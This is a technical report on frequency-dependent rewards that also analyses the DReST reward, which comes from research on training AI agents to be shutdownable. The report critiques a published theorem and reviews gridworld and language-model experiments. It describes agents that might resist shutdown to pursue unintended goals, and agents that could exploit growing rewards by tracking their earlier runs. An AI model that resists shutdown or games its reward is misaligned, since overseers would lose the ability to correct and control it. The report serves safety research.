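If A has a value of 3, B has a value of 1, and τ = 1, then A is e² (about 7.4) times as common as B, so their shares are 88% and 12%. Both options then earn 3.13.

The mixture depends on the difference between the two values under the entropy bonus and on their ratio under sharing. Adding 100 to both values leaves the mixture unchanged under the entropy bonus but brings it close to an even split under sharing. Doubling both values has no effect under sharing but raises A's proportion from 88% to 98% under the entropy bonus. Rescaling a reward for convenience may therefore change the mixture unintentionally.

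With the entropy bonus, the equal-reward mixture also maximizes total return. The two mixtures usually differ because shifting from one option to another changes the rewards themselves, an effect equal to p_i f_i′ for each option. Here f_i′ = −τ/p_i, so the effect is −τ for every option, and when the mixture shifts from B to A, the loss from making A more common exactly cancels the gain from making B rarer. With three or more options, the logarithm is the only penalty based on an option's own share that makes the two mixtures coincide for all values.

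The cancellation also simplifies the learning rule. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) derives a policy gradient that adds −τ ln p_i to the reward and has no separate term for the change in the bonus itself. For softmax scores, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) finds that each score changes at a rate proportional to p_i(f_i − f̄), which is the ordinary softmax rule applied to the frequency-dependent reward.

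*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) includes a derivation for language models that also shows how much return an agent loses by missing the best mixture. The derivation rewrites the total return as a constant minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the exponential mixture. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are the same. An even split between A and B earns 2.69, 0.43 below the maximum.

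The agent gives up some of its original reward for variety. With the 88% and 12% mixture, it averages 2.76 before the bonus, compared with 3 if it always chose A. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* gives an upper bound on this loss, which for a single choice is τ ln k, or 0.69 here.

In a task with several steps, the mixture also depends on whether an early choice gets credit for the entropy of later ones. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* points out that the standard policy gradient with an entropy bonus leaves later entropy out of its value estimates, while the "soft" version includes it. Suppose that A ends the task, B leads to a further choice among four options, and the bonus is the only reward. The standard version settles on A and B equally often. In the soft version, the later choice adds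 τ ln 4 to the value of B, so the agent chooses B 80% of the time, even if the designer wanted short and long tasks equally often.

Trainers can also measure how common an option is relative to a reference policy. They then subtract τ ln(p_i/r_i) from the reward, where r_i is the option's probability under the reference. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) notes that a uniform reference gives the ordinary entropy bonus up to a constant. The resulting p_i is proportional to r_i exp(v_i/τ). If the reference policy chooses A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, the trained agent chooses A 45% of the time, even though A is worth three times as much as B.

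Some learners behave as if they received an entropy bonus even when the reward contains none. In the limit of small steps, a variant of Q-learning that picks options by softmax at a constant temperature follows a replicator equation with exactly this logarithmic term, according to a theorem that Garrido-Merchán sets out.

### A penalty in proportion to use

The penalty in the report's opening example was linear, with f_i = v_i − cp_i. If every option in use earns the same reward λ, then p_i = (v_i − λ)/c. Adding up the shares of the k options in use gives λ = v̄ − c/k, where v̄ is their average value, and so

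p_i = 1/k + (v_i − v̄)/c.

With values of 3 for A and 1 for B, and c = 4, the shares are 75% and 25%, coincidentally the same as under sharing. With c = 1.5, the formula gives A a share of 117%, which is impossible. An agent that always chooses A then earns 1.5 from it, more than the 1 it would earn from B, so B disappears from the mixture.

With more options, one can remove those with negative shares and apply the formula again. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2.5 and 1, and c = 2. The formula gives 75%, 50% and −25%. Without the option worth 1, it gives 62.5% and 37.5%, and each remaining option earns 1.75. The removed option would earn at most 1, so its share stays at zero.

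Sharing and the entropy bonus never eliminate an option of positive value in this way, because v/p and −τ ln p grow without limit as p approaches zero. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm make a similar distinction between penalties on a learner's own policy. They call entropy "steep" because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Steep penalties keep every option's probability above zero, while a quadratic penalty, which is not steep, can reduce it to zero. The difference may be small in practice. The logarithm grows so slowly that with τ = 1, an option worth 20 less than the best one ends up with a probability of about two in a billion, so anyone observing the agent is unlikely to see it chosen.

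As with two options, the total-return maximum is only half as far from an even split, at

p_i = 1/k + (v_i − v̄)/(2c),

again for the options in use. With c = 1.5, the agent would earn most by choosing B 17% of the time, but a learner that takes rewards as given abandons B altogether.

| Reward for an option | Equal-reward mixture (A, B) | Average reward there | Total-return maximum (A, B) | Average reward there |
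|---|---|---|---|---|
| v/p | 75%, 25% | 4 | Any mixture that uses both | 4 |
| v − ln p | 88%, 12% | 3.13 | 88%, 12% | 3.13 |
| v − 4p | 75%, 25% | 0 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.125 |
| v − 1.5p | 100%, 0% | 1.5 | 83%, 17% | 1.58 |

Average rewards can't be compared across rows, because each row uses a different reward. The same method works for other penalty shapes, including DReST's, which shrinks the reward exponentially with the number of repetitions.

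### When similar choices count as repetitions

All these formulas treat the options as completely distinct, but an agent can often do nearly the same thing in several ways, such as giving one answer in two wordings. Suppose A comes in two wordings, each worth 3, and the trainer counts them separately. A's combined share rises from 75% to 86% under sharing and from 88% to 94% under the entropy bonus. Under the linear penalty with c = 4, each wording has a 50% share and B's share falls to zero.

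To prevent this, a trainer can penalise an option for the use of similar options as well:

f_i = v_i − c(K_i1 p_1 + … + K_ik p_k).

Here K_ij is the similarity between options i and j, and each option has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the two wordings of A have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to B, A's combined share returns to 75%.

Partial similarity weakens the penalty's ability to keep two options in use. If A and B have similarity s, each choice of A also lowers the reward for B, and only the fraction 1 − s of the penalty helps the rarer option. The mixture is then

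p = 1/2 + (v_1 − v_2)/[2c(1 − s)],

and with values of 3 and 1 and c = 4, B survives only if s is below one half.

Fitness sharing has a comparable limit. In a population entirely of A, each A earns 3 and a rare B earns 1/s, because every A adds s to B's niche count. B can spread only if s is below one third. Deb and Goldberg (1989) derived the general rule that the poorer solution survives if its similarity to the better one is less than the ratio of its fitness to the better one's. *Supplemental information for Ecological Theory Provides Insights into Evolutionary Computation* proves that this is the same condition ecologists use for the coexistence of two species, with similarity in place of niche overlap. Horn (1997), in *The Nature of Niching*, found that sharing can maintain a stable mixture even when niches overlap heavily, though less reliably as the overlap and the difference in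 fitness increase.

With three or more options, there may be several stable mixtures. If K is symmetric, meaning that i is as similar to j as j is to i, selection always increases the quantity

Φ = Σ v_i p_i − (c/2) Σ p_i K_ij p_j,

where the last sum runs over all pairs i and j. The slope of Φ with respect to p_i is f_i, and under the replicator equation Φ rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards over the agent's choices. Total return has c where Φ has c/2, so the two generally peak at different mixtures.

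A symmetric K is positive definite if Σ x_i K_ij x_j is greater than zero for every set of numbers x_1 to x_k that are not all zero. If the x_i are changes in the agent's probabilities, any shift raises the penalty on the options that gain, relative to the options that lose. Φ is then dome-shaped, with a single highest point. An agent that starts with every option in use converges to that point under both the replicator equation and the plain softmax gradient, though some poor options may have a share of zero there. If two wordings count as identical, K is not quite positive definite. The penalty then determines their combined share but not how the agent divides it between them.

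With other similarity measures, the outcome can depend on the starting point, so two training runs with the same reward function can produce a mixture in one case and a single repeated answer in the other. Suppose a judge decides only whether two answers are alike, and finds that Y is like both X and Z but that X and Z are not like each other. X and Z are worth 1, Y is worth 1.2, and c = 1. An agent that always gives Y earns 0.2, while X or Z would earn nothing. An agent that divides its answers evenly between X and Z earns 0.5, while Y would earn only 0.2, because it counts as a repetition of both. Both policies are stable because switching to an unused answer would earn less. If X and Z start out equally common, the agent ends up always giving Y if Y's share starts above 60%, and never giving it if Y's share starts below that.

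Gan and Warwick met a problem similar to the loss of Y in an early version of their own algorithm, which allowed niches to overlap. If a candidate belonged to two niches, the algorithm divided its fitness by both niche counts. On a test function with a peak at 0.7, the population split into two stable groups, one on each side of the peak, because candidates at the peak belonged to both niches and were penalised twice. Gan and Warwick solved this by dividing only by the larger count. A language model penalised for resemblance could likewise learn to avoid the best answer and give slightly worse ones close to it.

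A trainer can rule out competing stable mixtures by choosing a suitable measure of similarity. If each answer is represented as a vector and similarity is the inner product of two vectors, Σ x_i K_ij x_j is the squared length of a combined vector and can't be negative. It is zero only when different combinations of answers have the same vector, in which case the penalty is the same for each. Sorting answers into categories that do not overlap also rules out competing stable mixtures, but yes-or-no judgements of each pair and hard distance cut-offs do not guarantee this. The measure common in fitness sharing, in which similarity falls linearly with distance, is positive definite when the solutions lie on a line, but not always when they vary in several dimensions. Rewards that compare a language model's answers within a group depend on the same choice of measure.

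A positive definite similarity measure can still use the wrong distance scale. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the need to set the distance cut-off in advance the major flaw of fitness sharing, since the designer rarely knows how far apart the good solutions are. The two lowest peaks of their test function lie at 0.681 and 0.934, and the lower is about half as high as the other. They do not overlap with a cut-off of 0.1, but raising it to 0.6 gives them a similarity of 0.58. This exceeds the ratio of their heights, so the lower peak would die out if these were the only two.

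Some systems need no distance measure, because their members compete for the same rewards. In a learning classifier system, a population of rules learns to sort examples, and rules that apply to the same example split the reward for it. Horn, Goldberg and Deb (1994), in *Implicit niching in a learning classifier system*, matched each part of this process to a part of explicit fitness sharing. Horn later proved that the two are identical when niches do not overlap. He also found that when three or more niches overlap, the equilibrium can take a lot of computation to calculate, and selection has difficulty reaching it.

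Similarity can also be asymmetric. A judge might count a short answer as a repetition of a longer one that contains it, but not the reverse. Φ then no longer exists, but a single mixture may still attract the learner. Garrido-Merchán gives Rosen's 1965 condition for a game to have only one equilibrium and for gradient learning to reach it with a suitable step size. For the similarity penalty, the condition again requires Σ x_i K_ij x_j to be positive for every shift of probability. If this condition fails and K is asymmetric, the shares may cycle indefinitely, as they can in rock-paper-scissors.

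## The DReST reward: which mixture its formula selects

An AI agent with goals that its designers did not intend might resist shutdown, because it could not pursue those goals after being shut down. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose training agents to have no preference about how long they run. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random, even with unequal odds. The DReST reward is meant to train an agent to choose at random between an earlier and a later shutdown, and to pursue its goals as well as it can in the time it has chosen.

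Thornley and colleagues do not want the agent to prefer an early shutdown, because it might then misbehave to bring one about. They also argue that an agent which chooses lengths at random in training would not resist shutdown half the time once in use. Outside training, an action usually changes the odds of shutdown at a given time rather than fixing when it happens. They argue that a competent agent with no preference between two lengths would not give anything up to make one of them more likely, and resisting shutdown nearly always requires giving something up.

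### The formula

Their agents move around a small grid that contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid many times. Each run is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In run i of a series, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier runs in the series in which the agent chose the same length as in the current run, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.9 in the main experiments. The divisor m is the largest total coin value the agent could have collected in a run of the chosen length, so c/m is the fraction of that maximum it collected.

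As an invented example, suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and an agent can collect coins worth 3 in a long run or 2 in a short one. A series of four runs might go as follows:

| Run | Length | Coins collected | N | Discount factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.9^0 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Long | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 | 0.949 |
| 3 | Short | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.9^(−1) = 1.111 | 1.111 |
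| 4 | Long | 1 of 3 | 2 | 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 | 0.316 |

The rewards add up to 3.376. In run 3, a third long run would have had a discount factor of 0.9, so the short run gave a higher reward. In run 4, the agent lost two thirds of its reward by missing coins. The discount factor depends only on the length, so among runs of the same length, the one with the most coins gets the highest reward.

The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had divided its runs equally. A length that the agent has chosen exactly that often has a factor of 1. Within a single run, this term multiplies the rewards for all lengths by the same number, so it does not affect which length pays better, but it gives later runs more weight. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the reward for a length grows by 5.4% each run the agent does not choose it.

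The agent must not be able to tell the runs of a series apart. In any run the less-used length earns more reward, so an agent that could see its earlier choices could learn to alternate, as some pigeons did. An agent that could count the runs but not see its earlier choices could still exploit the growing reward for a length it had not used. Suppose it collected every available coin, chose short runs for the first 51 of 64 runs and long ones for the last 13. The factor for long runs would have reached 14.7 by the time the agent first chose one, and the agent's total return would be about 160, compared with 67 for choosing at random. Neither agent would be choosing at random, so each would have a preference in the sense that matters here. Thornley and colleagues therefore make every run in a series look the same to the agent. In a follow-up with neural networks, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*,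 Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) also require that the agent has no memory of the lengths it chose before.

### The expected reward for each length

An agent that cannot tell the runs apart must choose each length with the same probability in every run. Call this probability p for one of the lengths. Each earlier run multiplies that length's discount factor by λ with probability p, and leaves it unchanged with probability 1 − p. On average it therefore multiplies the factor by

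1 − p + λp = 1 − (1 − λ)p.

Because the choices are independent, the average of λ^N after j earlier runs is this number to the power j. The term (i − 1)/k contributes a further λ^(−1/k) for each earlier run. Let v be the share of the available coins that the agent collects in runs of this length. Added up over the n runs of a series, the expected reward for choosing the length is then v G(p), where

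G(p) = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1), with r = λ^(−1/k)[1 − (1 − λ)p].

This is the frequency-dependent reward f of the earlier sections. As p rises, r falls, and so does G. The main experiments use two lengths, with λ = 0.9 and n = 64. In these settings, G is 520 for a length the agent never chooses, 66.9 for one it chooses half the time, and 18.8 for one it always chooses.

Each length's reward depends only on its own probability and falls as that probability rises, so only one mixture of all the lengths can give them equal rewards. In any other mixture, at least one length would be more common than in this one and earn less, while another would be rarer and earn more. Like other mixtures of this kind, it is stable when the learner takes small steps. If the agent collects all the available coins whatever length it chooses, every v is 1 and each length has a probability of 1/k, which is the even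 mixture the designers want.

While the agent is still learning to find the coins, the values of v may differ. DReST multiplies the reward by a penalty and does not subtract one, so only the ratio of the values matters, as in fitness sharing. For two lengths, the equal-reward mixture is close to

p = 1/2 + ln(v_1/v_2)/[(n − 1) ln(1/λ)].

This formula is like the one for a linear penalty, but uses the logarithms of the values instead of the values. As with a linear penalty, the agent can stop choosing an option entirely. The formula reaches p = 1, and is exact there, when one length is worth λ^(−(n−1)/2) times as much as the other. In the main settings this ratio is 27.6, so an agent that earned 30 times as much in long runs as in short ones would stop choosing short runs, despite the discount.

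A policy-gradient learner moves towards the equal-reward mixture if its algorithm credits each choice with only the reward from its own run, and towards the total-return maximum if the algorithm credits every choice with the return of the whole series.

### Whether an even split earns the most

Total return is also highest at an even split between lengths, according to Theorem 5.1 of Thornley and colleagues. They state that in any series of more than one run, every policy that maximises expected return is maximally USEFUL and maximally NEUTRAL. USEFULNESS is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. NEUTRALITY is the entropy, in bits, of its choice between lengths, and is highest when all lengths are equally likely.

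The part about USEFULNESS is correct because the discount factor is always positive, so collecting more coins in a run always increases the return. The part about NEUTRALITY is false for some values of λ and n, including those used in the main experiments.

To see this, suppose that there are two lengths and that the agent always collects every available coin. The expected return of a series is

R(p) = p G(p) + (1 − p) G(1 − p),

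and each G is a geometric series, equal to (r^n − 1)/(r − 1). With λ = 0.9, the multiplier λ^(−1/2) is 1.0541. At an even split, r is 1.0541 × 0.95 = 1.0014 for both lengths. Over 64 runs this gives G = 66.9 for each, so the return is also 66.9.

Now let the agent choose one length 30% of the time and the other 70%. For the rarer length, r is 1.0541 × 0.97 = 1.0225 and G is 140.0. For the more common one, r is 1.0541 × 0.93 = 0.9803 and G is 36.6. The return is

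0.3 × 140.0 + 0.7 × 36.6 = 67.6,

which is more than the even split earns. The same calculation for other policies, and for series of 32 runs, gives:

| Probability of the rarer length | Return over 32 runs | Return over 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.7 | 66.9 |
| 40% | 32.2 | 67.3 |
| 32% | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 29.3 | 67.0 |
| 0% | 15.9 | 18.8 |

Over 64 runs, the best policy chooses one length about 32% of the time and the other about 68%, and either length can be the rarer one. In this case it earns only about 1% more than an even split, and its NEUTRALITY is 0.90 bits out of a possible 1.

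An uneven policy gains because the reward for the rarer length grows as the agent keeps choosing the other. With a split of 30% and 70%, the rarer length's expected discount factor rises to 4.1 by run 64, while the other's falls to 0.29. Through run 42, the agent earns less per run than it would with an even split, because it mostly chooses the length with the lower reward and the other's reward has not yet grown enough to make up for this. From run 43 onwards it earns more. With only 32 runs, it never reaches that point, so the even split is best.

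Calculus gives the approximate boundary between the two cases. By symmetry, the slope of R is zero at an even split, which is a local maximum if the second derivative, 4G′(1/2) + G″(1/2), is negative. When λ is close to 1, G′ is roughly −(1 − λ)n²/2 and G″ is roughly (1 − λ)²n³/3, so the condition is that (1 − λ)n is less than 6. Keeping the next-largest terms changes this to

(1 − λ)(n + 1) < 6, approximately.

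With λ = 0.9, an even split stops being a local maximum when the series reaches 59 runs, and with λ = 0.8 this happens at 29 runs. In longer series, the policy with the highest return can be far from an even split. With λ = 0.9 and 256 runs, it chooses one of the lengths only about 4% of the time.

The error is in inequality 10 of the proof in the paper's appendix. Thornley and colleagues start with a policy that favours one length and change it one run at a time, beginning with the last, so that it chooses both lengths with equal probability. They try to show that every such change increases the return. Each change affects the reward in that run and, through the count of past choices, the rewards in later runs. They are right that it raises the reward in that run. Inequality 10 requires that it never lowers the total reward from later runs. They infer this from the fact that both policies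 have the same combined probability of choosing the two lengths in every run.

But later rewards also depend on how the agent divided its earlier choices between the lengths, and these rewards are larger on average when the division is uneven. Suppose an agent has completed ten runs and will choose each length with equal probability in the eleventh. If it chose each length five times, both discount factors are 1. If it chose one length eight times and the other twice, the factors are 0.73 and 1.37, which average 1.05. This second effect works against the theorem, but the theorem still holds in short series because the first effect is larger there.

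The theorem would be true for every series if the formula did not contain (i − 1)/k. A length that the agent chose M times would then earn 1 + λ + … + λ^(M−1) in total, in whatever order the choices came. Each further choice of a length would add less than the one before. Averaged over the agent's random choices, the total for each length would be

[1 − (1 − (1 − λ)p)^n]/(1 − λ),

a curve that flattens as p rises, so an even split would earn the most.

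Removing the term would have drawbacks, however. At an even split, the average reward in run 64 would be only 4% of the reward in run 1, so the agent would learn little from the later runs. With run-by-run credit, the less valuable length would also disappear from the mixture once the other was worth 6.4 times as much, compared with 27.6 times under the present formula.

Cullen and colleagues repeated the theorem in April 2026, and the May 2026 version of the original paper includes it unchanged. A June 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* presents the reward without the theorem. The trained agents' results do not depend on the theorem if the algorithm credits each run separately, because learning then leads to an even split for any λ and any series length, whether or not an even split gets the most reward.

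### Lengths of unequal value

The two kinds of credit lead to much more different policies when one length is more valuable than the other. Suppose that A is the more valuable length, that B is worth 1, and that the settings are again λ = 0.9 and 64 runs:

| Value of A | Share of A in the equal-reward mixture | Return there | Share of A at the total-return maximum | Return there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
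| 1 | 50% | 66.9 | 32% or 68% | 67.6 |
| 3 | 66% | 121 | 26% | 153 |
| 10 | 84% | 257 | 24% | 453 |
| 30 | 100% | 565 | 24% | 1,312 |

When A is worth 10 and the other length is worth 1, a learner that receives credit run by run ends up choosing A 84% of the time, with a NEUTRALITY of 0.62 bits. The highest total return comes from choosing A only 24% of the time. When the agent chooses A that rarely, the expected discount factor for A rises by almost 3% per run and reaches about 6 by the end of the series, so the reward for choosing A grows while the agent spends most of its runs on the less valuable length.

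Thornley and colleagues ran an experiment that can distinguish between the two. They removed the division by m, the best possible result for each length, to answer the objection that a designer would rarely know m in a realistic task. They trained agents in a grid where a short run could earn a coin worth 1 and a long run a coin worth x, keeping λ at 0.9 and varying x from 0.01 to 100. For each value of x, they trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward.

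At x = 1, the DReST agents were about equally likely to choose either length. At x = 10 they favoured the long run, and at x = 0.1 the short one. Their NEUTRALITY was above 0.5 bits for every x between 0.1 and 10, which means that they chose neither length more than about 89% of the time. These results fit the equal-reward mixture well, which predicts that agents choose the more valuable length 84% of the time at either end of the range. They don't fit the total-return maximum, at which agents would favour the less valuable length in series of 64 runs, the number used in the main experiments. The direction of the bias is needed to distinguish the two mixtures, because NEUTRALITY would also be above 0.5 bits at the total-return maximum, at 0.80 bits.

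The experiment supports Thornley and colleagues' reply to the objection. A designer who misjudges the relative value of two lengths by a factor of ten still gets an agent that chooses both. That may be enough for their purpose, since they count any random choice as a lack of preference. They compare an agent that chose at random and then paid to change the odds to someone who decides by tossing a biased coin and then pays to bias it further. That person could have just picked the option they wanted. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* likewise requires only a rough estimate of m.

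But this tolerance ends at a ratio of 27.6. Beyond that, the equal-reward mixture contains only one length, and an agent that always chooses that length has a preference by Thornley and colleagues' definition. The smallest and largest values of x, 0.01 and 100, are both beyond this limit.

Thornley and colleagues suggest lowering λ if the designer cannot estimate m well enough. With λ = 0.8 and 64 runs, the limit rises from 27.6 to about 1,100. But this limit, λ^(−(n−1)/2), is also the discount factor in the last run for a length that the agent has not yet chosen. A designer who wants to tolerate a thousandfold error must therefore accept occasional rewards a thousand times their normal size. Thornley and colleagues found that very large rewards made training unstable, so a better estimate of m is probably safer than a much lower λ.

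### How the trainers assign credit

Thornley and colleagues trained their agents with REINFORCE because they held that standard value-based methods cannot learn to choose at random. REINFORCE raises the probability of a choice in proportion to a return, and the programmer decides whether that return covers one run or the whole series. The direction of the bias in the unequal-value experiment is good evidence that the return covered one run for these agents.

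Cullen and colleagues trained the language model in their April 2026 paper with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a variant of REINFORCE that generates four answers to the same prompt and compares the reward for each with the average reward for the other three. Each series contained 32 answers, and the algorithm updated the model after every four. It had therefore finished learning from the first four answers before the model produced the fifth, and could not give them credit or blame for later rewards. Within a group of four, each reward affected the other answers only through the average used for comparison.

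This matters for the language model because Theorem 5.1 fails at its settings, λ = 0.8 and 32 runs. The policy with the highest return would choose one length about 30% of the time and the other 70%, and its return would be 2% higher than that of an even split. When training credits each answer separately, the model should instead move towards an even split.

Cullen and colleagues also trained gridworld agents with two other policy-gradient algorithms, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic). These algorithms credit earlier actions for later rewards, but only within what the program marks as one episode. If each run is an episode, each choice of length gets credit only for its own run. If the whole series is one episode, some credit crosses between runs, more in A2C than in PPO because of the settings Cullen and colleagues used. But these agents trained with λ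 = 0.9 and series of 32 runs. With those values, an even split is both the equal-reward mixture and the total-return maximum, as long as the agent collects an equal share of the available coins in short and long runs.

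## DReST in training: gridworld agents and language models

If an agent collects every available coin, DReST rewards two run lengths equally only when the agent chooses each half the time. Thornley and colleagues tested whether training produces this even split in the simplest kind of agent, one that keeps a table of separate probabilities for every situation in a single gridworld. Each run lasts four moves, or eight if the agent steps on a button. The coins are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the best an agent can do is collect the 2 in a short run and the 3 in a long one.

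Ten agents trained with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins. Every agent played 2,048 series of 64 runs, and λ was 0.9 for the DReST agents. To make the agents explore, the program at first replaced half of their moves with random ones, then lowered this share to one in a thousand by the middle of training.

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and collected the 3. Their average NEUTRALITY was 0.20 bits, about the same as for an agent that chooses one length 97% of the time. The DReST agents averaged 0.99, equivalent to a split of roughly 55% to 45%. Their USEFULNESS was slightly lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.94 for the ordinary agents. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, because each run trains both the choice of length and the collection of coins.

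The DReST agents also came close to maximum NEUTRALITY in eight further gridworlds. In one of these, the most valuable coin was so far away that neither kind of agent learned to collect it. The DReST agents took the only available coin in short runs and a coin worth 2 in long runs, when they could have had 3. Long runs therefore earned at least two thirds as much as short ones. At that ratio, the equal-reward mixture contains at most 56% short runs, which is still close to even. In another gridworld, the agent could turn towards a long or a short run at many points. The trained agents chose evenly over the run as a whole but not at each point, because DReST counts only the final length.

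### How strong the penalty has to be

Thornley and colleagues found that a weak penalty was not enough, though in theory it should be, because an even split is the equal-reward mixture for any λ and any series length. They trained eight agents at each of 40 settings, with λ between 0.5 and 0.99 and series of 8 to 1,024 runs. NEUTRALITY stayed low when λ was close to 1 and the series were short, but when λ was low and the series were long, training became unstable and the agents collected fewer coins.

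Weak penalties probably fail because the agent is still learning to find the coins. With λ = 0.99 and eight runs, the equal-reward mixture drops one length entirely once the other is worth 1.04 times as much. If the agent happens to collect 5% more of the available coins in long runs than in short ones, training pushes it towards choosing only long runs. By the time it could do equally well in both, short runs may be so rare that a policy-gradient learner takes a very long time to bring them back.

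Strong penalties fail because they make some rewards too large. With λ = 0.5, an agent that has made five long runs in a row gets 5.7 times the normal reward for a short one. After 63 long runs, the multiple would be about three billion, and a single update could push the policy far past the even split. Thornley and colleagues capped rewards at 5 in this experiment, and without the cap such settings were especially unstable. Cullen and colleagues found the same trade-off with PPO when they searched over values of λ and series lengths from 4 to 64 runs.

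### Neural networks in unfamiliar gridworlds

A table of probabilities doesn't help an agent in a gridworld it has never seen, so Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 small gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. The training set consisted of 34 basic layouts and their reflections, rotations and shifted copies. No test gridworld was a variant of a training one. Training lasted 100 million moves.

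Each series took place in one gridworld, and DReST counted repetitions only within the series. To avoid the penalty, an agent therefore had to mix long and short runs in each gridworld, rather than make long runs in half of the gridworlds and short runs in the other half.

| Algorithm and reward | USEFULNESS in training | USEFULNESS in testing | NEUTRALITY in training | NEUTRALITY in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
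| PPO, ordinary | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents kept most of their mixture of trajectory lengths in the test gridworlds, where rewards no longer corrected their behaviour. An entropy bonus cannot explain this, because the DReST A2C agents received none and mixed about as much as the DReST PPO agents, which received a small one. The ordinary PPO agents also had an entropy bonus but settled on one length in every gridworld.

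Even in training, NEUTRALITY was about 0.84 rather than 1. This fits the theory if the agents collected a larger share of the coins at one length than at the other, since the equal-reward mixture is then uneven. A NEUTRALITY of 0.84 in every gridworld would mean a split of 73% to 27%, and one length would have to earn about twice as much as the other. The same average could come from agents that always chose one length in about one gridworld out of six and split evenly in the rest. Always choosing one length would count as a preference under the definition that DReST's designers use. The published averages fit both possibilities. Cullen and colleagues hold that any substantial randomness is enough, so they did not aim for the highest possible NEUTRALITY. When they chose the settings for PPO, they weighted USEFULNESS at 0.7 and NEUTRALITY at 0.3.

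More varied training made the mixture generalise better. After 20 million moves, PPO agents trained on only the 34 basic layouts had a NEUTRALITY of 0.52 in the test gridworlds, while those trained on all 976 had 0.81. Longer training may have made the mixture generalise worse. By 100 million moves, the 0.81 had fallen to 0.75, although NEUTRALITY in the training gridworlds had risen.

The DReST agents were more USEFUL than the ordinary ones in new gridworlds, which Cullen and colleagues had not expected. The drop in USEFULNESS between training and testing was 49% smaller with DReST for PPO and 35% smaller for A2C. They suggest that random choices keep an agent from fitting the training gridworlds too closely. But USEFULNESS is relative to the length an agent chose, and the two kinds of agent chose different lengths. If short runs are easier in an unfamiliar gridworld, agents that make more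 of them will score higher without having learned more. For PPO, Cullen and colleagues also tried 48 combinations of settings with DReST and only 18 with the ordinary reward. Scoring short and long runs separately would show how much of the advantage is real.

In PPO and A2C, a trained critic estimates expected reward. Under DReST, the reward for the same action changes from run to run, and Cullen and colleagues worried that the critic's estimates might oscillate in response. Any oscillation did not stop the agents from learning a mixture. The five agents trained with each algorithm scored similarly, and the standard deviation of their NEUTRALITY in testing was at most 0.013.

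Using at least 8,192 moves per update probably helped. If a run takes five moves, this is about 50 complete series of 32 runs, so the critic learns from an average over many different counts. However, Cullen and colleagues recorded scores only once every million moves, so faster oscillations would not appear in their results.

### Language models that choose a length

In the latest version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. The models answered multiple-choice questions about tasks of different lengths rather than carrying out the tasks. In one question, the task is to write a policy memo, which will be rated from 0 to 10. If the model keeps the default shutdown time of 40,000 timesteps, it can deliver a memo that scores 7 or 6. If it requests extra time, up to 60,000 timesteps, it can deliver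 one that scores 10 or 8. A model that behaves as intended chooses at random between the 7 and the 10.

Cullen and colleagues trained the models on 2,048 such questions, each repeated 32 times to form a series. They then tested the models on 500 questions about other kinds of task and measured the probability of each answer directly.

Before training, Qwen chose a long option with an average probability of 99.5% and Llama with 78.9%. After training, the probabilities were 48.7% and 50.2%, and both models almost always picked the better of the two options for the length they chose. Average NEUTRALITY was 0.998 for Qwen and 0.999 for Llama. NEUTRALITY cannot exceed 1 on any question, so both models must have split almost evenly between long and short options on nearly every question, rather than requesting extra time for some tasks and not for others.

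Qwen changed more than one might expect, given how rarely it chose short options at first. At its original rate, it would have chosen one only about 330 times in the 65,536 answers of the training run. But DReST gives an unusually large reward for choosing a short option when such choices are rare, and the same network answers every question, so each short choice could make short choices more likely on other questions too.

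The April version of the paper used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and questions about coins in a gridworld. Cullen and colleagues trained one copy of the model with DReST and another with an ordinary reward. On 1,000 test questions, the DReST model chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, while the other model always chose the long one. Both reached maximum USEFULNESS, but the DReST model took considerably longer.

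### From random lengths to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues respond to the objection that an agent that chooses lengths at random might also resist shutdown at random. They begin their reply by pointing out that actions in the real world only change the odds of an early or late shutdown. For example, allowing shutdown might give a 99% chance that it comes early, and resisting might reduce this to 1%. They argue that a competent agent must see its choices this way, because if it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept a bet against that length on any terms.

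Thornley and colleagues next consider what an agent will give up to change the odds. In their example, an ice cream shop uses a wheel to determine which flavour a customer gets. A customer with no preference between the flavours would not pay the shop assistant a dollar to bias the wheel. Suppose someone picks flavours at random on days with a free choice, but pays a dollar to make vanilla more likely on days when the shop uses the wheel. This person could keep the dollar and get the same overall mix of flavours by choosing vanilla more often on the free-choice days. Thornley and colleagues expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour from capable agents.

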